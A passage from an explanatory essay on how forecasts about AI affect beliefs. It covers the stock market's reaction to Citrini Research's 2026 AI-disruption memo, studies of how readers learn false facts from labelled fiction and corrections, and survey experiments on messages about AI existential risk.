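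Choe's report does not mention the memo. It attributes the fall to President Trump's increase of a new tariff from 10% to 15% over the weekend, and to investors' fear that AI would undercut existing companies. Several companies also had bad news of their own.

| Company | Fall on 23 February | News that might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk | 16.4% | Disappointing trial of a weight-loss drug |
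| IBM | 13% | Anthropic's post on modernising COBOL, an old programming language |
| CrowdStrike | 9.8% | Anthropic's tool for finding security flaws |
| KKR | 8.9% | Named in the memo; lenders to software companies were already falling |
| American Express | 7.2% | Named in the memo |
| DoorDash | 6.6% | Named in the memo |
| United Airlines | 5.2% | Snowstorm |

The figures for KKR, American Express and DoorDash are CNN's, as quoted in Observational Epidemiology's *More takes on Citrini* (2026). The Defiant, a digital finance website, cited a post on X that gave a slightly different fall for American Express, 7.9%. According to The Edge Singapore, shares in Blackstone also fell at least 6%, and those in Uber, Mastercard, Visa, Capital One and Apollo at least 4%.

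DoorDash is the best evidence that the memo mattered. It delivers restaurant meals, so its prospects have little to do with COBOL or security software, and the memo made it the main example of a business that AI agents would ruin. The evidence that the memo moved the S&P 500 is much weaker. The memo had been public since Sunday, yet the index opened roughly flat on Monday and briefly rose before it fell, according to *Mr. Market's Malign Mood* (Sosnick, 2026), written that day. The memo may have needed time to spread among traders, or the later fall may have had more to do with other news.

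The next day the S&P 500 rose 0.8% and recovered nearly three-quarters of its loss, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday, 2/24/2026* (2026). The Dow recovered 45% of its loss. The chipmaker AMD had announced a large deal with Meta, and Semafor's *AI-fueled stock slide subsides* (2026) also credited Anthropic's announcement of partnerships with software companies, which made it seem less of a threat to them.

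Card companies' shares mostly did not rebound with the index. By Tuesday afternoon, Visa and American Express were about level with Monday's close and Mastercard was up about 0.5%, according to The Defiant, although Capital One had risen about 4%. Good news about chips lifted the index without reversing most of the card companies' losses, so the rebound does not prove that investors had panicked and then changed their minds.

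### An event study of the same days

Economists usually measure the effect of news on a share price with an event study. They estimate how a share normally moves with a benchmark, work out what it should have done on the day, and call the difference the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × benchmark return)

Here α is the share's usual drift and β is how strongly it usually follows the benchmark. If a share with an α of zero and a β of 1.2 falls 7.2% on a day when the benchmark falls 1%, its abnormal return is −6%.

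No event study of the memo itself seems to exist, but Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, covered the same days while studying how investors reacted to Anthropic's claims about modernising old software. From 23 to 25 February, eight companies that service such software, including IBM, had an average abnormal return of −6.4%, compared with −2.6% for sixteen financial companies that use it.

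Gong also reports the changes without 23 February, which are −0.9% for the service companies and +0.3% for the financial ones. The difference from the full figures implies that almost the whole fall came on that Monday, about 5.5% for the service companies and 2.9% for the financial ones. Anthropic published its COBOL post that day, which was also the first trading day after the memo, so the dates cannot separate the effects of the two.

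Banks and insurers that depend on old software should save money if AI makes it cheaper to replace, and Gong had expected financial companies to do better than service companies. They did, but they still fell. One possible reason is that the memo predicts trouble for card issuers and insurers, and Gong's sample includes American Express and Capital One, though Gong doesn't discuss the memo. The benchmark is also a problem because one of its seven technology companies is ServiceNow, whose collapse the memo describes. If the memo pushed down ServiceNow's share price, it also lowered the benchmark and hid part of its own effect on the other companies.

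A study designed around the memo would face similar difficulties. Citrini Research named companies because it thought AI threatened them, so their shares would probably fall on any alarming AI news, even without the memo. *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* (Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu, 2025) shows that the standard method gives wrong answers when its model of normal returns is wrong, as it almost always is. The bias is worst in volatile periods and when the timing of the event depends on market conditions, and both were probably true here. The most convincing test would compare the hourly share price of each named company with that of a close rival the memo left out.

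### How much belief would explain the fall?

A share price can fall a lot without anyone becoming convinced of a disaster, because a small rise in the chance of a large loss is enough. In the memo the S&P 500 peaks near 8,000 and then drops 38%, to roughly 5,000. That is about 28% below its level on the Friday before publication. If investors price shares at their average expected value, then approximately:

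fall in price = rise in credence × loss if the scenario happens

Even if the memo had caused the whole 1% fall in the index, a rise of less than 4 percentage points in the probability investors gave the scenario would then be enough to explain it. After Tuesday's recovery, the index was 0.3% below Friday's close, which corresponds to a rise of about 1 point. A rise of that size might be reasonable if the memo were sound evidence for a neglected risk.

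Suppose investors' credence in the scenario rose by 4 points and they thought American Express, one of the named companies, would be worthless if it happened. By the same equation, its shares should have fallen by 4%, but they fell by 7.2%. Belief in the whole scenario therefore can't account for both falls. Some investors may have accepted a narrower claim, for example that AI agents will find ways around card fees, which could come true without a 10% unemployment rate. Others may have sold for reasons that had little to do with believing anything in the memo.

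One such reason is that traders expected other people to sell. A trader who thinks the memo is nonsense but expects it to knock 5% off DoorDash by the afternoon can profit by selling in the morning. Michael Burry, who is famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, had shared the memo, commenting that it made him look optimistic, and traders could reasonably expect his followers to notice. Shah told reporters that his fund held "a set of shorts", or bets on falling prices, against businesses it expected AI to disrupt, according to Prof G Media's *Did Markets Overreact to Citrini's AI Scenario?*. This suggests that Shah believed at least part of the argument, but it also gave him a reason to want others to believe it.

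Nobody seems to have asked the sellers what they believed, so the price falls are evidence about behaviour but cannot show how much the memo changed anyone's beliefs.

### Was the argument any good?

The memo would not have distorted belief if it contained good reasons that investors had overlooked, but Krugman thinks it contained none. He accepts that AI could disrupt many middlemen, but says this was already well known, and he rejects the claim that such disruption would cause a slump. Streaming destroyed video rental shops without causing a recession. People who lose their jobs to AI will spend less, but AI will also lower prices, which leaves everyone else with more to spend.

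Krugman allows one exception. If the losers from AI were deep in debt, they might cut their spending by more than the winners increased theirs. He says there is no evidence for this, but Citrini Research tries to make that case with its chains of private loans, insurers and $13 trillion of mortgages. The dispute is therefore largely about how much the people and companies most exposed to AI owe, and who would bear the losses if they could not pay.

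The trading firm Citadel Securities published a longer rebuttal by its strategist Frank Flight, which Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, summarises. Flight made four main points:

- Job postings for software engineers were up 11% on the year before, and surveys showed that daily use of AI at work was stable.
- New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, even when the technology itself is improving fast.
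- Replacing office workers on this scale would need vastly more computing power. That would raise its price until people were cheaper for some tasks.
- Higher productivity lowers prices and raises real incomes, and people find new things to buy. John Maynard Keynes predicted a 15-hour working week in 1930 because he underestimated how much people would want.

The first point is the weakest against a story set in 2028, because few people would expect mass layoffs to appear in the data two years earlier. The third is stronger because it identifies a brake on a spiral that the memo describes as having none. But the brake would work only if computing stayed expensive, and the memo assumes that it keeps getting cheaper.

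Lichtenberg reports a counter-argument to Flight from the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky, who pointed to the "Engels' pause", a period of British industrialisation when output per person grew while wages stagnated. If that happened again, Flight could be right that AI makes the economy richer while many workers end up worse off. This would support part of the memo, but not its 38% fall in share prices.

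The rebuttals are mostly about the economy as a whole, while the sharpest price falls were in particular companies. Someone could accept everything Flight wrote and still think that AI agents threaten DoorDash's profits. Krugman partly accepts this narrower claim. The claim was not new, but the memo may have made investors think about companies such as American Express, which few had associated with AI.

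### A market that was already nervous

Investors had been selling shares on AI news for weeks. Fortune (2026) reported in mid-February that new Anthropic tools had driven down the shares of companies serving lawyers and financial researchers, and that a little-known start-up had done the same to wealth managers' shares. On 12 February, a former karaoke company worth $6 million promoted its AI logistics platform. An index of trucking companies fell 6.6% and one large freight broker lost 15%, according to Bloomberg's *Former Karaoke Company Drags Logistics Into the 'AI Scare Trade'* (2026).

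The karaoke company's announcement contained no story about 2028, yet it was followed by an industry-wide fall in share prices about as large as DoorDash's. This suggests that a dramatic format wasn't necessary to frighten investors that month. Matt Levine, a Bloomberg columnist quoted by Observational Epidemiology, joked that someone could go on television, name a company, say "AI" and walk off, and its shares would drop 10%, but added that it helps if the argument is well written. Van Geelen gave Bloomberg a similar explanation, according to Oninvest. He said that the reaction surprised him and that the memo had set off worries investors already had.

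A nervous market best explains the size of the reaction, and the memo's argument best explains which companies suffered most. The story format probably helped the memo reach so many people, but there is no evidence that it made readers believe the forecast more than a plain report with the same argument would have. A plain version might have gone unread, in which case the format moved prices by drawing attention to the memo.

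Krugman compares the episode with 1938, arguing that the Depression and the approach of war had made Americans ready to panic about Martians, just as tariffs and a possible attack on Iran had made investors uneasy in 2026. The comparison is misleading in one respect, because the frightened listeners of 1938 thought they were hearing the news, while investors knew the memo's 2028 date was fictional. But people exaggerated both stories in retelling them. Linas wrote that a piece of speculative fiction "moved the Dow 821 points", which attributes the whole move to the memo, though the new tariff and Anthropic's COBOL post also contributed. Krugman was more careful and said only that it "may have played a role".

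## Whether labels, warnings and corrections protect readers

People who publish AI scenarios usually add a notice that the story is not a prediction. Citrini Research did so in its preface, and the *AI 2027* team added a note about its later median forecasts some months after publication. Such notices help only if they affect what readers believe, and only while readers remember them. Nobody seems to have tested either condition with an AI scenario, but psychologists have run similar experiments with short stories containing false facts, stories labelled as invented, and news reports that a later article corrected.

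Research on misinformation can help predict what readers retain from a labelled scenario. Suppose an author writes that Chinese spies steal an AI model in 2027, under a clear notice that the events are invented. A reader who ignores or forgets the notice may end up with the same belief as someone who read a false news report. The scenario is still not misinformation, which is a false claim presented as true, so the research has no bearing on whether the author behaved badly.

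A notice also applies to only some of the text. *AI 2027* contains facts about 2025, invented events and a sincere forecast. A sensible reader would believe the facts, treat the events as illustrations, and trust the forecast only as far as its evidence supports it. But she has to work out for herself which sentences are which, and experiments suggest that readers are bad at this.

### False facts from short stories

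Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning Facts From Fiction*, gave people short stories that mentioned real-world facts, some of them wrong, and then a general knowledge test. Readers used both the correct and the wrong information in their answers, and did so more after reading the stories repeatedly. They knew they were drawing on the stories, but they also became more likely to think they had known the answers before the experiment, even wrong answers that people rarely gave without having read the stories.

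A reader could likewise remember that a date appeared in *AI 2027* and still feel that she knew it before reading the story. She would then treat the story as confirming the date, when it was her only source for it.

*Credible narrators and misinformed readers* (2023) shows how large the effect can be. In its first experiment, 72 students read stories that referred to facts correctly, falsely or neutrally. For example, a character might want to cross "the Pacific, the world's largest ocean", the Atlantic described the same way, or just "the world's largest ocean". The students then took a test and were asked to leave blanks rather than guess.

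| What the story contained | Gave the right answer | Gave the wrong answer used in the stories |
|---|---|---|
| The correct fact | 51% | 4% |
| No answer | 31% | 5% |
| The wrong fact | 21% | 37% |

The stories taught true facts as well as false ones, so students who ignored fiction altogether would have missed the true ones. Prior knowledge doesn't seem to help much either. In *Creating illusions of knowledge* (2013), people repeated a story's errors on questions they had earlier answered correctly, including those they had answered with the highest confidence. They picked up errors about facts they had known as often as about facts they had not.

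*Learning errors from fiction* (Marsh and Fazio, 2006) reports three experiments on protecting readers from errors in stories. Warning students that the stories contained errors did not make them rely on the stories any less. Rewriting the stories at a level suited to 11-year-olds, which should have left readers more attention for checking, did not help either. The only method that helped was having readers press a key whenever they noticed an error, and they still repeated some errors. According to the blog OnFiction (2013), readers repeated only 5% of the errors they had noticed, so most of the rest were probably errors they had missed.

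Readers would find an AI scenario much harder to check than a fact such as which ocean is the largest, because nobody can look up whether an AI company will automate its research in 2027.

Absorption in a story does not seem to be why readers learn its errors. *Learning misinformation from fictional sources* compared a story with a list of sentences containing the same kind of errors. Readers found the story more engaging but learned more errors from the list. They also learned more errors from the story when they had to fill in missing letters, which made them attend to individual words. Readers might therefore learn more of an AI scenario's invented details from a bulleted summary than from the scenario itself.

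Readers' opinion of the narrator does affect what they believe. In the second experiment of *Credible narrators and misinformed readers*, 52 students read a story told either by a well-read woman with an excellent memory or by a forgetful one who tended to invent details. Students repeated 53% of the false facts from the reliable narrator and 39% from the unreliable one, but learned true facts equally well from both. In the earlier equation, *d* was positive for the unreliable narrator, because readers became better at telling true facts from false ones. The author had mentioned her unreliability throughout the story, which a preface cannot do.

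David Rapp and colleagues found that people also used less of the false information in stories with unrealistic settings, such as fantasy worlds. AI scenarios, by contrast, are set only a few years ahead among recognisable governments and companies, and their writers advertise their credentials.

### Telling readers that a story is invented

Appel and Malečkar tested labels directly in *The Influence of Paratext on Narrative Persuasion*. They used "Murder at the Mall", the story from Green and Brock's experiments, in which a psychiatric patient kills a child. Their 186 participants, from a British online panel, read either this story or an unrelated one. An introduction described the murder story as non-fiction, as fiction, or as a fake, meaning an invented story whose author had claimed it was true. The label appeared again in bold capitals on the next page.

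Everyone then rated statements about how dangerous psychiatric patients are. In a separate survey, 135 students had said how much they would trust each kind of story.

| Label | Expected trustworthiness (out of 5) | Belief that patients are dangerous (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-fiction | 4.15 | 4.79 |
| Fiction | 2.71 | 4.94 |
| Fake | 1.70 | 4.46 |
| Unrelated story | not asked | 3.90 |

People understand the labels, since they trust fiction much less than non-fiction. Yet the story convinced readers as much when it was labeled fiction as when it was labeled non-fiction. Labeling it a fake reduced its effect, but only by about half compared with labeling it fiction, from 1.04 points to 0.56. Only participants who enjoy thinking hard were less convinced when the story was labeled a fake than when it was labeled non-fiction.

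These readers had seen the label, in capitals, minutes earlier, so they had little chance to forget it. If the result carries over to AI scenarios, readers could remember that a story was invented and still believe what it implied. But the result does not show that labels are useless. Even as non-fiction, the story describes a single crime and is weak evidence about psychiatric patients in general. The largest mistake was generalising from one case, which no label addressed. The statements also mixed facts with attitudes, such as whether patients should be allowed out during the day.

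Telling readers afterwards that a story was inaccurate does no better. In an experiment with 160 people, some read a story about drug addiction labelled as fiction and others read it as fact. The researchers then told some of the second group that the story was inaccurate, either through an honest mistake or because the author had lied. Readers thought worse of the lying author, but the story changed attitudes in every group, and the correction did not reverse the change. When readers who had been told of the inaccuracies circled the parts of the story they rejected, their answers suggested that they were trying to adjust for them without much success.

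After a general retraction, readers have to guess which parts were wrong. The disclaimer "This is not a prediction" has the same problem, because readers cannot tell whether it applies to the date, the sequence of events or the whole idea of rapid progress. But the story affected only beliefs that it directly implied, such as whether neighbours can lead someone into taking hard drugs, and not readers' sympathy for addicts or their views on drug policy.

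### Two weeks later

Readers might remember a claim but forget its label. Shortly after reading fiction, people can usually say which information came from the story, but Marsh and her colleagues found that they were less accurate a week later. If readers forget a label, their belief in the claim could grow. This would be a sleeper effect, which researchers looked for in studies of humour but did not find.

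Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, reported such an effect in 81 people at the University of Cologne. Most read a 19-page story about a student's kidnapping, in which the characters mentioned eight true claims and eight false ones, such as that exercise weakens the heart. The rest read part of an unrelated novel. Half of the participants rated their agreement with statements about these claims immediately, and the other half two weeks later. Compared with reading the novel, reading a false claim shifted ratings towards it by 0.34 points on a nine-point scale immediately and 0.61 points after two weeks. The true claims had no reliable effect at either time.

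The evidence for growth is weaker than the title implies. The two figures come from different groups of 29 people. Based on the published standard errors, the 0.27-point difference has a 95% interval of about −0.1 to 0.6, so the effect may not have grown at all. The significant result was a wider gap between true and false facts, partly because agreement with the true ones rose slightly. The experiment does show that the false beliefs lasted for two weeks. Appel and Richter also found signs that readers were less sure of their answers just after reading a false claim, and about as sure as usual two weeks later.

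They attribute the growth to readers forgetting where the claims came from, but they did not ask whether readers remembered the source. They suggest that reminding people of the source when they give their answers might remove the growth. Rahmani and colleagues pooled experiments on films and broadcasts and found effects of similar size whether researchers measured them at once or after a delay, which is evidence that such effects last but not that they grow. However, those experiments mostly tested whether people agreed with a drama's message, not whether they picked up facts mentioned in passing, so belief in such facts might still grow.

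### Correcting a claim afterwards

False information often keeps affecting people's reasoning after they read a clear correction, even when they remember the correction. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. Some communicators recommend writing corrections as stories because they think people understand and remember stories better. Ecker, Butler and Hamby (2020), in *You don't have to tell a story!*, tested this advice in three experiments with 2,279 people and registered their analyses in advance.

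In the first, 770 Americans read invented news reports. One report blamed a wildfire on arson, and a second article corrected this. The plain correction stated that investigators had found a fallen, rotten power pole. The story version followed a fire chief who inspected the scene, noticed the rot and worked out the cause. Either one minute or two days later, participants answered questions such as whether "Devastating wildfire intentionally lit" would be a suitable headline.

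The two kinds of correction worked equally well. The results were 12 to 18 times more probable if the formats did not differ than if they did. Judging from the published test statistics, each version removed roughly four-fifths of the false claim's effect on people's reasoning. Corrections worked slightly less well after two days.

The second experiment used common myths, such as that stress causes stomach ulcers. The story version of the ulcer correction described a scientist who drank a broth containing the bacterium responsible, to prove his theory. Again, the format made no difference to belief. People who answered two days later believed the myths about half a point more, on a scale from 0 to 10, than people who answered after a minute. The third experiment used controversial claims, where stories might have overcome resistance, but they had no advantage there either.

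A forecaster whose scenario has misled people can therefore correct it in plain prose. But the wildfire correction replaced the false cause with the true one, and corrections to forecasts often can't do the same. Nobody yet knows the true date of AGI, for example. A correction to *AI 2027* could at least explain why the team chose that year for the title, since "Our median is not 2027" corrects the date without explaining where it came from.

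### Which warnings help

*Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) compared two warnings that people read at the outset. A warning that explained in detail how corrected information continues to influence people reduced that influence more than a general reminder that the media do not always check facts. Combining the detailed warning with another plausible explanation of the event reduced it further but did not eliminate it.

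Research on eyewitness memory also favours specific warnings. *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment* cites a meta-analysis by Hartmut Blank and Céline Launay, in which warnings worked better when they identified the misleading details or explained how misinformation affects memory. *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event* adds that many kinds of warning reliably reduce errors, including warnings that come after the misinformation.

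Early warnings are not clearly better than late ones. *Vaccination against misinformation* describes an experiment on invented claims about fair trade in which warning people beforehand worked, but refuting the claims afterwards worked better. Some other studies conflict with this result. Warnings about a scenario may work best both before and after it, because a reader who knows what to look for still needs to know, at the end, which parts its authors doubted. Kemp and colleagues (2024) note that later reminders can also reduce the influence of misinformation, depending on their design.

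The warning that failed in Marsh and Fazio's experiments resembles the usual notice on a scenario, since both apply to the text as a whole. Nobody seems to have tested a more specific notice, such as "we think there is a 20% chance of progress this fast, and we invented the spies". It would probably work better, though the results above suggest that it would still leave readers with some false beliefs.

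### Sharing without believing

People who share a headline do not necessarily believe it. In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021) showed true and false political headlines to about 1,000 Americans, asking some whether the headlines were accurate and others whether they would consider sharing them. People distinguished true from false far better when judging accuracy. For example, one false headline reported that more than 500 members of a migrant caravan had been arrested with suicide vests. About 16% of Republicans thought it was accurate, but 51% would consider sharing it.

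Most participants nevertheless said it was important to share only accurate news. Pennycook and colleagues concluded that people on social media often fail to think about accuracy, and found that asking them to judge the accuracy of a single headline improved what they shared afterwards. A later study of more than 34,000 people in 16 countries found a similar gap between how people judged headlines and what they were willing to share. The benefit of the prompt is modest. When Pennycook and David Rand pooled 20 experiments in 2022, prompts reduced people's willingness to share false headlines by about 10%.

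Someone may share *AI 2027* because it is gripping, or to mock it, without believing much of it. Their followers may see the post without the label saying it is only a scenario. Suppose 70% of the people who hear this label mention it when they pass the scenario on, and people who never heard it cannot mention it. After three retellings, only about 34% of listeners would have heard the label (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Some of the rest may come to believe the claim because they have met it several times, as happened with repeated headlines.

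### A month after reading

No experiment has tested whether readers of a labelled AI scenario still remember the label a month later. The longest delay in the experiments described here was two weeks, and their stories did not contain forecasts. Theorists also disagree about how people keep fact and fiction apart. *Memory of fictional information* (2023) argues that remembering where a claim came from cannot fully explain how people do this, so testing whether readers remember the label might not capture everything that protects them.

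Forgetting a label could considerably raise readers' average belief in a forecast, even without new evidence. In a hypothetical example, readers who remember the label give the forecast a 15% chance of being right, and readers who forget it give 35%. If 90% remember the label on the first day, the average is 17%. If only half remember it a month later, the average is 25%. But if labels affect belief as little as they did in Appel and Malečkar's experiment, the two groups would hardly differ and forgetting would change almost nothing.

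Researchers could test whether labels protect readers by randomly assigning people to read a scenario with a general notice at the front, the same scenario with a probability beside each main event, or something unrelated. They would ask separately about the label and about how likely people think the events are, including events invented for the scenario. They should also question different people on the first day and a month later, because answering the first round of questions could itself help people remember the story. Marsh, Meade and Roediger found that after a week, stories had their strongest effects on questions that people had already answered in the first session.

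## Experiments on messages about AI risk

Most research on presentation uses trivia, health advice or political news, but a few researchers have shown people real messages about the dangers of AI and asked what they believed afterwards. The messages usually raised people's estimates of the danger, with average increases of 1 to 11 percentage points. These studies seldom show whether presentation caused the increase, because the messages they compared also made different arguments.

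### News articles and videos

In December 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that campaigns on threats to human survival, ran ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Before and after reading or watching one item about AI risk, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century. The average estimate across all ten surveys rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised estimates by an average of 4.8 percentage points more than articles did.

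The ten items differed in much more than format, so what looks like a format effect may have other causes. Otto's *Paper Summary* (2023) lists three videos and seven articles. The videos were a warning from Elon Musk, a clip by the YouTube star PewDiePie and a CNN segment about Stephen Hawking's fears. The articles included a 500-word explainer from Vox, an opinion piece from the Washington Post and three Dutch newspaper articles. One reader of the study thought the CNN segment had worked well because of Hawking's reputation. Another replied that an article mostly about Hawking had unremarkable effects, and that most of the CNN segment was an interview with a documentary filmmaker who speaks very smoothly. The filmmaker's delivery may have persuaded people, or he may have had better arguments.

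The study also had no control group. People who answer a question, read an alarming article and answer the question again can guess which way the researchers expect them to move. The observatory's other measure asked people to list likely causes of human extinction, and counted them as more aware if AI appeared or moved up in their second list. It counted everyone else as unaffected, including people who moved AI down. An article with no effect would therefore score above zero if some people reordered their lists at random.

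A follow-up in April 2023 with 350 Americans and seven items shows that content can matter a lot within a single format. An article in *Time* by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky raised the average estimate by 11 points, while another *Time* article raised it by about 4. That gap is larger than the earlier gap between videos and articles. The Existential Risk Observatory also tested a video and an article from Fox News. The video raised the average estimate by about 8 points and the article by about 4, but the article raised concern slightly more, by 0.9 points on a ten-point scale against 0.7.

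With 50 people per item, such differences could easily be due to chance. If individual answers changed with an SD of 15 points, the average change for 50 people could be off by about 4 points in either direction. The observatory also found that longer articles and more trusted outlets tended to have larger effects, so article length and trust in the outlet could also explain any difference between formats.

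In December 2022, 7% of the Existential Risk Observatory's American participants named AI when asked for three possible causes of human extinction. By 2026 the figure was 34%, according to the observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, which warns that the measure is rough. Messages that in 2022 introduced many people to the idea that AI could cause human extinction would now reach more people who have already heard it, and would probably change their views less.

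### An argument about music

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, ran surveys of about 570 Americans in 2024. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered, read one of eleven short arguments, and then gave their estimate again. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that the average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points in the main survey. About 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer twice.

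One of the eleven arguments was a control. The survey introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a great deal to making music. Participants found it the third most compelling, although it was the third worst at raising their p(doom). How compelling people find an argument therefore doesn't reliably show whether it changed their minds, or even whether it was relevant.

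The answer format also affected the results. Before they had read anything, people who chose from buttons marked with ranges gave substantially lower estimates than those who used a slider or typed a number. One of the researchers suspected that buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. People who used sliders changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to put a slider back in exactly the same place. An average shift of 1.3 points is small compared with these effects.

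In the first survey, the researchers printed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 participants, 21 lowered their p(doom), 7 raised it and 12 did not change it, and many of those who lowered it said they had found the argument fairly compelling. When the researchers removed the counterarguments in later surveys, estimates rose overall. The surveys were small and taken at different times, but the comparison suggests that a two-sided message can make people less worried. Whether that is a mistake depends on how good the counterarguments were, which nobody measured.

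The argument from expert opinion did worst, though participants may have been reasoning well. The argument was that experts put a substantial probability, such as 5%, on human extinction. Participants' initial estimates averaged 24%, though half started at 11% or less. Someone who starts at 24% and learns that experts say 5% has good reason to lower her estimate, even though the researchers meant the figure to alarm her.

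### One evening and eight weeks

In March 2026, about 180 people came to a talk at Harvard on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its co-author Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned and challenged him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports results for the 89 people who completed both surveys.

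People chose from seven ranges to estimate the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people chose the same range both times. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which exaggerates the change because the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of another.

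How much people moved depended on how familiar they already were with the subject.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert (by their own account) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

People who already know the arguments learn little from hearing them again, so their likelihood ratios should be close to 1, while newcomers may have much to learn. Sensible updating would therefore produce the pattern in the table, but so would a skilled speaker who could sway only the uninformed. After about an hour with one speaker, the newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. That increase is worrying because researchers disagree so widely on the question.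 The median answer to a similar question in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%.

Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who chose to attend such an event are unusual, and that they may have felt pressure to report more worry afterward. The study had no control group, and one of the two researchers was the speaker. The ten experts are too few to support a conclusion, since only two of them changed their answers.

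In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours reading, forecasting and arguing with the other side, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The institute reported that the sceptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

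Percentages make changes near zero hard to see, so the sceptics' change looks negligible beside the Harvard audience's. The next table compares the odds instead. The comparison is rough, because the odds calculated from an average estimate are not the same as the average of people's odds.

| Group | Before | After | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory, average | 13.5% | 20.3% | 1.6 |
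| AI Impacts, average | 24% | about 25% | 1.1 |
| Kestin and Soares, average | 50.5% | 56.9% | 1.3 |
| Sceptical forecasters, median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 1.2 |
| Concerned experts, median | 25% | 20% | 0.75 |

By this measure, the sceptics moved nearly as far as the Harvard audience. But the concerned group's odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 210 times as high after eight weeks. Many participants also said their estimates had changed for reasons unrelated to the arguments. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

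The institute had chosen these people because they disagreed, and they had already thought about the question, so they were probably harder to persuade than a general audience. The sceptics typically gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps and said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds.

### Fear, hope and human-sounding language

Researchers come closer to testing presentation when they randomly assign people to different versions of the same message. Johanna Roniger did this with 1,200 Americans for her master's dissertation at Oxford. One group read nothing about AI risk, and each of the other three read a different version of an article saying that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One version focused on the danger, one emphasised promising efforts to reduce it, and one moved from fear to hope.

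The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. Among readers of the fearful article, 9% rated the risk of extinction "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. Readers found the fearful article the least credible, which offset part of its effect. Support for a federal AI regulator was higher in all three article groups than in the control group. It was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles were not significant.

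The difference in perceived risk is not purely a format effect, because readers of the hopeful article learned that people were working on solutions, which is a reason to think a catastrophe less likely. The study also used only one article for each emotion, so another feature of the articles could explain the results. Roniger warns that the dissertation tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Roniger also says researchers still need to compare ways of conveying AI risk, including analogies, technical explanations and sample scenarios.

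*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) separates wording from content most carefully. It addresses the common complaint that writers hype AI by describing it as if it were human. The researchers edited published articles about chatbots and recommendation systems into two versions each. One version might say that nobody fully understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages of these articles. The analysis covered 815 people who had passed a reading test.

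The human-sounding language made little or no difference. When the researchers pooled the two technologies, the results supported no effect on 12 of 13 measures and were inconclusive on the other. The measures included whether people might lose control of AI and whether it would replace human experts. With roughly 360 people per version, the experiment could reliably detect effects of about 0.2 SD. It could have missed one as small as the effect of clear print on belief in trivia, which was 0.13 SD. It also could not test the effect of meeting such language every day for years.

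A fifth group of 97 people read excerpts from articles about catastrophic risks. Afterward, they thought AI was worse for society and safety testing less effective than they had thought before, so a single session of reading can change opinions. But the results were inconclusive on whether the reading changed their views on whether people might lose control of AI, which is the belief closest to a forecast. The researchers compared this group only with its own earlier answers, so the changes could partly reflect what participants thought was expected of them.

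AI experts may be just as hard to persuade with a vivid scenario. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) randomly assigned 111 AI experts to read one of four texts: an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a dramatic account of rapid progress towards superintelligence; a sober argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell; an older essay about dangerous technologies; or a news article that didn't mention catastrophe. Experts' agreement with statements such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" shifted slightly, and by similar amounts whichever text they read. They liked Russell's excerpt best.

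Only 87 people reached the final part of Field's survey, or about 22 per reading. With so few people, the study could reliably detect a difference between two readings only if it was larger than about 0.8 SD, so it rules out little beyond a very large advantage for the dramatic text. One participant complained that a reading offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization", which suggests that drama can also put experts off.

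### When the claim changes

Other experiments kept the style constant and varied what the message claimed. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group saw five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity, another saw five about present harms such as bias, and a third saw five about benefits. A control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that any differences between the groups would come from the content.

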